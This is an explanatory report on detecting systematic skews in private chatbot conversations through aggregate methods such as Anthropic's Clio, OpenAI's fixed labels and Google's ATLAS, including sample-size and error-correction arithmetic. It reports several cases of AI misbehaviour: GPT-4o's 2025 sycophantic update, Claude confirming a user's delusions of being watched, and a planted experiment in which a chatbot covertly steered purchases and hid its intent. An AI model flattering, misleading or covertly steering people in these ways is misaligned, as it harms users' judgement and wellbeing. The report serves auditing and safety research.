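# Detecting systematic skews in private chatbot conversations without reading them

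## What is a systematic skew, and why can no single chat reveal it?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation, using a language model trained on large amounts of text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). People use chatbots to draft letters, compare products and make sense of elections, mostly in conversations that nobody else sees. If a chatbot slightly favours one party, one brand or whatever the user already believes, it can do so millions of times a day while every conversation looks ordinary and helpful.

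A systematic skew is a consistent lean in a chatbot's answers, relative to a stated comparison, that shows only across many conversations. Consistency matters because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may recommend two different laptop brands when asked the same question twice. One tilted answer is therefore weak evidence of a skew, which is the lean that remains after random variation averages out over many answers. The comparison must be stated because a lean can only be measured relative to something.

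Some skews affect every user the same way. For example, a chatbot may describe one political party's policies slightly more warmly no matter who asks. Other skews depend on which group the user belongs to. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a chatbot serves people worse when they write in certain dialects, such as African American English or Singaporean English. A user who gets worse answers can't see the better ones that others get. Still other skews appear when the developer (the company that runs the chatbot and holds its conversation logs) replaces one version of the model with another. These differences matter for detection because comparing this month's answers with last month's will miss a skew that was present in both months, and averaging over all users can miss one that helps one group and hurts another.

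### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy.

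OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

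OpenAI's pre-release tests missed this. The new version did well on the standard sets of test prompts, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Staff who tried the model by hand said that it felt off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it.

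The company did have a measurement across many conversations, but it was misleading because it measured how much users liked the chatbot. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), an overview of research on chatbot design, cites evidence that users consistently prefer sycophantic chatbots to less flattering ones and trust them more. A developer that tracks only satisfaction will therefore record this skew as an improvement.

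Users exposed the update by posting screenshots over the weekend to ridicule it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which the chatbot warmly encouraged someone who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions another in which it appeared to tell a user that it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about a day.

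A screenshot of a single chat proves only that the chatbot once gave a bad answer. These screenshots carried weight because there were so many, and because the people posting them remembered how ChatGPT had talked to them before and could roughly compare it with an earlier model. The comparison was very rough, since people post the most absurd examples, and no number of screenshots can establish prevalence, the share of conversations that have a given property. The method also works only on gross cases. After the outcry, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was milder but which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had himself counted among the updates that were too sycophantic. That version stayed in place for hundreds of millions of people, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

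### Why a skew in answers needs a comparison

Conversation logs contain two kinds of skew, one in what users ask and one in how the chatbot answers. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used a tool of the same name, which Anthropic built to summarise conversations with its chatbot Claude without a person reading them. They found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese turned to elder care more often than others did. Counting is enough to measure this skew in what users ask, without deciding how much talk of elder care would be right. The newsletter Free Systems did a similar count for politics in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026). It found that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026 concerned politics, and that 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. These figures don't measure whether the advice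 leaned politically.

Detecting a skew in a chatbot's answers takes a comparison as well as a count. Suppose that 70% of its answers about a proposed tax argue in favour of it. If 70% of the users asked for arguments in favour, the chatbot did what they wanted, but if most of them asked a neutral question, something is wrong. The count is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the answers with those given to the mirror-image request, those another group got to the same question, or those of an earlier model.

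In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a model matched requests about subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan. A second model then scores how evenly the two answers treat their subjects rhetorically. In one example, a model asked to criticise Christianity gave a long list of harms, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered something narrower. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own. The leading models tested scored between 25% and 47%, where higher means more even treatment. The researchers conclude that this uneven treatment is "only detectable in aggregate".

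But those scores depend on which topics are paired. Someone had to decide that gun control and Second Amendment rights are counterparts, and that a fair chatbot would treat them alike. Where the evidence favours one side, equal warmth towards both would itself be a distortion. The definition requires a *stated* comparison so that readers who reject the pairing can also reject the finding.

Randomisation gives a cleaner baseline where it is available. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored, so chance would put sponsored books at 20% of choices. They made up 22.4% of choices on an ordinary search page that ranked them near the top, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot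 reported any steering, and this fell to 14.6% when the researchers told the model to hide its intent. The experiment shows that a skew can be this large without most users noticing it. It is not evidence that any developer sells recommendations in this way, because the researchers planted the skew themselves.

### How many conversations it takes

Most skews of interest are probably much smaller than that one. Take a chatbot that should favour options A and B equally often and in fact favours A in 51% of its answers. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives the formula for the number of observations, N, that a test needs:

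N ≥ ( (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.51 × 0.49)) / 0.01 )² ≈ 19,600

The 0.01 is the lean to be detected, which is the difference between 51% and an even 50%. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a perfectly even chatbot would trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real 51% lean four times in five. Because the lean is squared in the denominator, smaller leans require many more answers. Detecting a 55% lean takes about 780.

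The 19,600 are *relevant* conversations, in which the choice between A and B comes up. If one chat in a thousand touches the subject, finding them takes about 19.6 million chats, which would take a person who held ten a day more than five thousand years.

One in a thousand is a plausible assumption. If the share were half a percent, as Free Systems found for politics as a whole, 3.9 million chats would be enough. Counting only political chats that end in advice raises the requirement to about 130 million. The share also varies over time. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity was below 0.5% of use overall and just over 1% in the weeks before the US election.

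Comparing two groups of users, at 50% and 51%, takes about 39,000 relevant conversations from each group, because both percentages are uncertain. Someone or something also has to judge which option each answer favoured. If the judge gets one answer in ten wrong, equally in both directions, a true 51% is measured as 50.8%, and the number of conversations needed rises from 19,600 to about 30,700. The formula also treats conversations as independent, but repeated chats by the same person are not.

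### Who can see what

Anyone can check a newspaper or a broadcast. Every reader of an edition gets the same front page, rivals read it too, and a researcher can go to the archive years later and count what it covered. Anthropic presents the one-to-one format of chats as lowering the risk of amplification, because there is no feed to promote a message. That seems fair, but the format also leaves no public copy for outsiders to inspect.

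An auditor (a person or body outside the developer that tests the chatbot's behaviour) can ask the question directly, 19,600 times if need be, and so avoid the factor of a thousand. But the auditor's answers can differ from those users get, because chatbots now adapt to what they have stored about each user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the bare models' answers with those that 800 users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini got by pasting the same prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the bare models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. Some of that gap may come from the developers' standing instructions to the chat product rather than from personal history, but either way an auditor who tests the bare model can get different answers from users. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer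 to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds the same problem with standard tests run through the API, the connection that programmers use.

Users see only their own conversations, while the developer can, in principle, see all of them. ChatGPT alone handled about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At ten messages to a conversation, 19.6 million conversations would accumulate in about two hours. But a developer that holds the logs may not search them for a given problem. In the spring of 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

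Auditors have had little access to such logs. Anthropic (2026) says they must choose between analyses published by companies, which often address the company's own questions, and public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. In a pilot that spring, it let three outside research groups investigate their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations, but gave them only categories and percentages. If one conversation in a thousand is relevant, a sample of that size contains about 250 relevant ones, enough to detect a lean of 59% but not one of 51%. Auditors cannot insist on more data, because *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* points out that a chatbot's owner has no obligation to respond to an outside audit. A state can create that obligation by law, but it also has the most power to misuse the results. A government that can ask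 how a chatbot talks about the opposition may go on to ask which users had those conversations.

### How to count without reading

No staff could read 19.6 million chats, and few users would want them to. Developers therefore use a labeller, a language model that reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as which of two options the assistant favoured. They then add up the labels to get the prevalence, the share of chats that received a given label. This works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's release checks had no question about sycophancy.

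To find patterns that nobody has thought of, software can turn a short description of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Requests for help with a cover letter would have similar embeddings even if no two of them shared a sentence. Conversations with similar embeddings form a cluster, and the developer releases only the cluster's title, description and count.

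A machine has still processed every one of those private conversations, and whoever can change its question can make it look for something else. That is one danger, that measurement becomes surveillance. The other is that the developer, or the chatbot itself, behaves well only where the audit is looking. Four families of method try to find skews in spite of both:

- The developer can run labellers and clustering software over its own logs and publish only totals, sometimes under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what comes out.
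- Users can export their own chat histories and give them to researchers, a practice known as data donation.
- Auditors can set up simulated users, scripted or model-driven accounts that talk to the chatbot in the role of a person with chosen traits.
- A developer can let outside researchers put their own questions to its logs while the conversations themselves stay out of their sight.

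## How can software summarise millions of chats without a person reading them?

Summarising a conversation requires reading it. In the systems that developers run on their own logs, language models do the reading, and at least one model receives the full text, including any names. The systems then limit how much of that text reaches a person, so "without reading" refers only to reading by staff.

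The best-documented example is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) chose to study it in *CLIOPATRA* partly because rival developers leave out necessary details about their own systems, such as the instructions they give their models.

### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Marta Nowak tells Claude that her bakery in Leeds, Nowak's Buns, needs a laptop for its accounts. She has £600 and can't decide between two brands, Alder and Birch. Claude compares them and recommends the Birch. Marta, the brands and the outputs below are fictional, but the steps and settings are the ones Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2024.

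Clio starts from a random sample of either conversations or individual answers. If it samples conversations, Marta's short chat is as likely to be selected as a long one. Sampling answers and then keeping one per conversation makes long chats more likely to be selected, which changes every percentage calculated from the sample. An analyst can also narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used one to pick out chats that touched on American politics or voting.

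Clio then asks the same questions, called facets, about every conversation. A simple program can answer some of them, such as how many turns the chat had. For the rest, Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. The model receives Marta's whole conversation and the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Anthropic instructed it to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. It might answer that the user wanted to compare two laptops for a small bakery's bookkeeping on a limited budget. This answer leaves out Marta, Leeds, Nowak's Buns, Alder and Birch.

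Another model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so this one is close to the embedding for a florist who wanted a computer for invoices and far from the one for a baker with a failing sourdough starter. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into k clusters. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can run into the thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret, because spammers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could pass before it formed its own cluster.

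Next, Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts. The second condition matters because one person can have a hundred similar chats. Clio keeps Marta's cluster if enough other people also asked about a cheap office laptop.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now writes the cluster's title and a two-sentence description. It receives only summaries of conversations, 50 chosen at random from inside the cluster and the 50 closest from outside, so that it can describe what sets the group apart. The title might be "Recommend laptops for small business administration". If the cluster holds 400 conversations, Marta's summary has a one-in-eight chance of being chosen, but her chat counts towards the total either way.

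The same model then grades the title and description for privacy:

- A 1 means that the text could identify an individual.
- A 2 means that it could identify a particular organisation or community.
- A 3 means that it narrows things down to a few thousand people.
- A 4 means that identification would take a good deal of extra context.
- A 5 means that nothing in it is identifying.

Anthropic treats scores of 3 and above as acceptable, and Clio removes clusters with lower scores. Marta's cluster would get a 5. A description that mentioned Nowak's Buns would probably get a 2, because Anthropic gives that score to an example in its instructions that names a bubble-tea shop. It gives a 5 to another example, about a user with questions on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, presumably because the names of famous politicians don't identify the person asking.

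Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, because thousands of titles are too many to browse. Sonnet takes about 40 similar clusters at a time and proposes broader headings for them. It merges duplicate headings, assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best, and renames the headings to match the clusters assigned to them. Marta's cluster might sit under "Advise on buying electronics", which might itself sit under "Help with shopping decisions". An analyst can browse the hierarchy as a tree or view the clusters on a map, coloured by another facet such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

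This whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, and more than 90% of that went on the small model that reads every chat. Detecting a 51% lean on a subject that comes up in one in a thousand chats requires 19.6 million chats, which would cost about $9,600 at the same rate.

### Where the recommendation went

The cluster records what Marta asked for but not what Claude told her. If Claude had recommended the Birch to 90% of the people in the cluster, the title, description and count would be the same as if it had split its recommendations evenly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures can also hide clusters about some public figures and organisations. This is a serious loss for anyone looking for skews, because they often need to see the names of parties and brands.

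An analyst can recover this information by adding a facet with fixed answers that records whether the assistant recommended Alder, Birch or neither. This would work because Clio bans proper nouns only in open-ended answers. It could even show that recommendations were balanced overall but leaned heavily towards Birch among small businesses. But someone would first have to suspect a skew in laptop recommendations.

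A vaguer question about the chatbot's replies would need less foresight. Clio can cluster the answers to any open-ended question about a conversation, such as "How did the assistant respond to the user's plans?" If OpenAI had run something like that on ChatGPT's logs every day in April 2025, it might have seen a growing cluster of extravagant praise. This is a guess based on Clio's design, since the published tests concern what users asked for.

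### How Anthropic tested Clio in 2024

For the main test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Overall accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about 18 harmful topics. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

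People also checked the individual steps on real data. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The faulty ones usually left out some of the subjects covered in a long chat. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

To test privacy, a model used the five-point scale to grade 5,000 real conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw chats and 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2, and no cluster description scored below 4. The model had previously graded 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The researchers had planted fictional private details in about half of those examples.

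These are good results for sorting chats by subject, and they come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. But the main test was fairly easy, because Claude wrote each conversation to fit a single topic and then did the sorting. The test also shows little about how well a model can judge whether an answer is skewed, which is harder and has its own errors. The privacy test used ordinary chats, whereas Annamalai and colleagues extracted private details from a local copy of Clio by planting chats written for that purpose.

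### Who can still open a chat

Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. The 2024 validation of Clio was an exception, since reviewers had to read 200 conversations to check the summaries. Half were random chats that no safety system had flagged.

Anthropic also runs a separate version of Clio to enforce its rules. That version skips the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy grading, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. A small group of authorised staff can see these results, and designated reviewers may then open conversations that look like violations. Because the two versions share most of their components, the separation between research and enforcement depends mainly on the company's settings and access rules, which users can't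 inspect.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI's researchers started from a list of categories instead. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language-model tool called Privacy Filter first removed identifying details. Five labellers then read the message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and each chose from a set list of answers:

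- whether the message was related to work
- which of 24 topics it belonged to
- whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done or was just expressing a feeling or view
- which of 332 work activities from a US government database it matched, if any
- whether the user's next message showed satisfaction with the answer.

The software would probably label Marta's question as work-related, "Purchasable Products" and "Asking". The researchers saw only labels like these, never the text, even after the filter had cleaned it. They also reported nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users. If the data included 99 anaesthetists, for example, they would have to leave that figure out or include it in a broader group such as medical professionals.

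To check the labellers without opening private chats, the team compared the labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. This protects privacy better than Anthropic's review did, but WildChat may be unrepresentative. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found that a large share of the conversations were requests for image-generator prompts, and that the mix of uses was quite unlike Claude's.

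The sample also excludes people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, and all deleted conversations. This creates a risk of selection bias, which is error caused by differences between the conversations studied and those left out. For example, the sample could not show whether a chatbot treated teenagers differently.

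Only the satisfaction label gives any information about ChatGPT's answers. Satisfied reactions were about three times as common as dissatisfied ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Users tend to like flattery, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out during that period, so the rise in satisfaction is not evidence that the answers had become less skewed.

### Google's mixture of the two

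Google combines clusters with fixed categories. For *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), the company processed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. The interactions came from the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine and the free tier of the Gemini API. Filters removed personal details, a labeller separated work-related interactions from the rest, and a model summarised each interaction. Software then grouped the summaries into clusters and discarded any with fewer than ten users, leaving 550,407. Finally, a model assigned each cluster to a category from official US statistics. Work clusters went under occupations and their tasks, and the rest under activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time.

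Sorting chats into official categories lets researchers compare them with outside data. For instance, the share of chats about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. This is still a skew in what users ask, but it is measured against a stated baseline, which a home-made list of clusters lacks.

The system is much less reliable with finer categories. On artificial conversations, it separated work from non-work correctly 93.7% of the time. It chose the right one of 23 broad occupational groups for 72% of clusters, the right one of 1,016 job titles for 42%, and the right one of 18,797 tasks for 23%. Most errors were close to the right answer, such as business and finance instead of management. Jobs are hard to tell apart when they share tasks. Buying office equipment, such as Marta's laptop, could be the work of a shop manager,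 a bookkeeper or a purchasing agent.

The 72% for Google's system and the 94% for Clio aren't directly comparable, because Google deliberately made its test conversations messy, with typos, fragments and pasted files, and because occupations overlap more than broad topics do. Iscenko and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options each time the model had to choose, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. Without the shuffling, the model's preference for those positions could have been mistaken for a pattern in the chats.

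### Discovery or comparable counts

Clustering is worth the effort when it finds a pattern that nobody would have thought to look for. In 2024 Anthropic used Clio to find a large cluster of chats in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which Anthropic shut down.

Another case, involving Anthropic's existing safety filters for harmful chats, is closer to the kind of skew this report covers. For each cluster, the researchers compared how often the filters flagged its conversations with how worrying a labeller rated them. The filters were too strict with job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and with players asking about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They were too lenient with translations of sexually explicit text. These were errors in the filters, not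 in Claude's answers, but the same procedure could be applied to answers. Asking the same question about every conversation provides the measurement, and grouping the results by cluster shows where the skews are, including in topics that few people would think to put on a checklist.

Cluster sizes are harder to use. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum, so the boundaries k-means draws are partly arbitrary, and a new sample can shift them. Two clusters may also describe the same behaviour. If "Recommend laptops for small business administration" shrank from 0.4% of chats in May to 0.3% in June, people might have lost interest in laptops, or a neighbouring cluster might have absorbed some of its chats.

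Fixed labels make it possible to compare results over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and readers can treat this as a change in use if the labeller's errors stayed constant. Outsiders can use the same categories. A study of donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), adopted OpenAI's 24 topics so that its figures could be compared with the company's.

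That study also shows the drawbacks of such borrowing. The categories reflect what the company thinks matters, and "Practical Guidance" groups questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice. A chatbot could be cautious about medicine and dogmatic about religion, and an average over that category would hide the difference. The labellers also ran on OpenAI's models, so the company supplied the tool used to measure its own product.

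Fixed labels also help analysts find skews, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *SHIP*. A clustering system puts each conversation into one group, which mixes its subject with everything else about it. Giving each conversation several fixed labels produces a table in which an analyst can compare any two columns, such as the recommended brand and the user's language. However, the table misses anything left out of its list of categories. SHIP is designed to combine the benefits of both approaches. It starts from the questions that analysts want to answer, works out which columns they need, and uses a model to propose categories from the chats themselves. It then releases an artificial table with similar statistics, under differential privacy. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes Urania, which applies the same mathematical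 protection to clusters.

A developer with ordinary tools can also use the two designs in turn. If a cluster of extravagant praise appears, the developer can write a fixed question about praise and apply it to samples from before and after the latest update. This works only if the earlier conversations have been kept. Google's finished ATLAS dataset, for example, contains neither the conversations nor their individual summaries. This is good for privacy, but it means that nobody can use the dataset to investigate a new question about the chatbot's answers.

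## What skews have companies measured, and how reliable are the numbers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also used labellers on their chatbots' answers. Their main results come from five studies published between October 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI designed the earliest to compare users directly, so it measures a skew. The other four describe the chatbot's answers or count those that break a written standard. They reveal a skew only where the researchers compared results between models, subjects or dates.

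### Comparing users and comparing models

ChatGPT can remember a user's name and draw on it in later chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether the name changed the answers. They took 1.1 million opening messages that paying users wrote in English, removed personal details, and had OpenAI's models answer them again under different names. One set of names was typical of women or men, and another was typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The researchers replayed only the opening message because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

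One message asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model suggests nursery projects to a user with a woman's name and circuits to a user with a man's name, the pair of responses fits a stereotype, but chance can also produce it. A model that ignored names and picked each meaning half the time would produce a stereotyped pair a quarter of the time and a reversed pair another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones, so that such a model would score zero on average.

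For models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of messages and below 1% on every type of task. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked it for a story. The answers did not differ significantly in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality. The stereotype rate was roughly twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user wrote, so an auditor who supplies the name in the wrong way could misjudge the size of the skew.

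OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the design is still the cleanest of the five because only the name changes between otherwise identical requests. For the same reason, it misses any skew triggered by how people write or what they ask about.

Comparing models on real traffic is harder, because people bring different requests to different models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A labeller listed the values that Claude's answers expressed and recorded whether Claude supported or resisted the user's values. Most of the results are descriptive. For example, helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of these conversations and professionalism in 22.9%. Nobody has said how often a fair chatbot should express professionalism, so these figures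 can't show a skew.

The researchers also compared models. Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of its conversations and strongly resisted them in 9.5%, compared with 28.4% and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people most often used Opus to write academic papers, and its users expressed values more often. In creative writing, Opus still gave strong support more often than Sonnet (58.7% compared with 37.2%), but it resisted less often (7.9% compared with 10.5%). In software development, Opus gave strong support less often than Sonnet. At least some of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from what people asked them to do.

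Privacy protections made this kind of check harder because the tool released totals for only two properties at a time. To relate three properties (users' values, Claude's values and the type of response), Huang and colleagues had to draw a new sample of 1.5 million conversations and process each type of response separately.

### Counting answers that break a standard

The lowest figure comes from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The labeller, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five faults:

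- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying those views
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side of a question when the user had not asked for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI developed these criteria on about 500 test questions and then applied them to a sample of real traffic. It did not state the size of that sample or how often the labeller made mistakes.

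The figure is low partly because most chats have nothing to do with politics, as OpenAI points out. Free Systems found that half a percent of American conversations with Claude were political. If the same share of responses were political here, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% would be 250,000 answers a day.

The 0.01% figure also doesn't show which way the biased answers lean. It would be the same whether two thousand answers tilted left or a thousand tilted left and a thousand tilted right. A labeller that sees one answer at a time will also miss uneven treatment of matched requests, such as those about Christianity and Islam. The figure therefore estimates how many answers are visibly biased, and a chatbot could have a systematic skew without raising it. OpenAI did find that, on its test questions, emotionally charged liberal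 prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over their own judgement. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for these harms in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of all conversations. In some of these, users believed they were being watched and followed, and Claude told them the evidence was "CONFIRMED".

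Moderate or severe problems of any kind reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1% in software development. Part of this gap reflects users' behaviour rather than a skew in Claude's answers. Two of the three ratings measure how far people delegated moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, which they rarely do while fixing code.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited time, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the overall increase.

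But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so troubling conversations can make up a larger share of the rated ones without becoming more common overall. The researchers could not separate this from an effect of the new models. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to troubling conversations more often than to others.

Of these studies, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to the check that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, and found 37,657 in which someone wanted advice about their own life. A labeller judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made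 up 12% of the advice conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

These differences do show a skew relative to other subjects. Claude leaned towards the user's side more when the subject was a partner than when it was, say, a career. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Part of that second gap may come from the definition of sycophancy. The labeller checked, among other things, whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that test in a conversation without a challenge.

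Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples. It then had newer models continue the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was deliberately hard, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may also favour the newer model.

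### Why a rare fault produces mostly false alarms

Each of these percentages is the share of conversations that a labeller flagged, and a labeller can miss a real case or flag a conversation that has nothing wrong with it. A labeller's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations contain some fault, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases. It also flags 2% of the other 999,000, which adds 19,980 false alarms. The apparent prevalence is 20,880 in a million, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times the true figure. About one in 23 flagged conversations has the fault.

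Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they use a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction to recover the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00088 / 0.88 = 0.001

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if no conversation had the fault. The denominator is the rate at which the labeller flags conversations with the fault minus the rate at which it flags conversations without it.

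This works only if the developer knows the error rates very precisely. If the specificity were 98.1% instead of 98%, the same 20,880 flags would imply a true prevalence of 0.21%, more than twice as high. If it were 97.9%, they would imply a prevalence slightly below zero. To measure a specificity of 98% to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 75,000 conversations that don't have the fault.

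The published checks are far smaller. Huang and colleagues tested their main labels on 80 conversations. Reviewers accepted 98.8% of the lists of values that Claude expressed and 90% of the labels for support or resistance. Six people shared the reviewing, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether they agreed with one another. Even a labeller that got all 80 right could have a true error rate as high as 3.7%.

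The 0.076% in the disempowerment study, for example, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. The screening model had passed 110,233 conversations to Claude Opus 4.5, so if Opus wrongly rated just 1% of them as severe, false alarms would account for almost the entire finding. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Opus's ratings came within one step of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-step scale, because a labeller that always answered "mild" would come within one step of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

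Missed cases make less difference here. In a check on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the rate only from 0.076% to about 0.086%.

Low figures are still informative, because false alarms can only make a rare fault look more common than it is. The claim that severe distortion is rare is therefore safer than any estimate of the exact rate. The same applies to OpenAI's figure for political bias. If the labeller flagged fewer than 0.01% of responses, false alarms also made up less than 0.01%. But it may have missed many biased answers. If it caught only one in ten, the true rate could approach 0.1% of all responses, which might be a fifth of the political ones.

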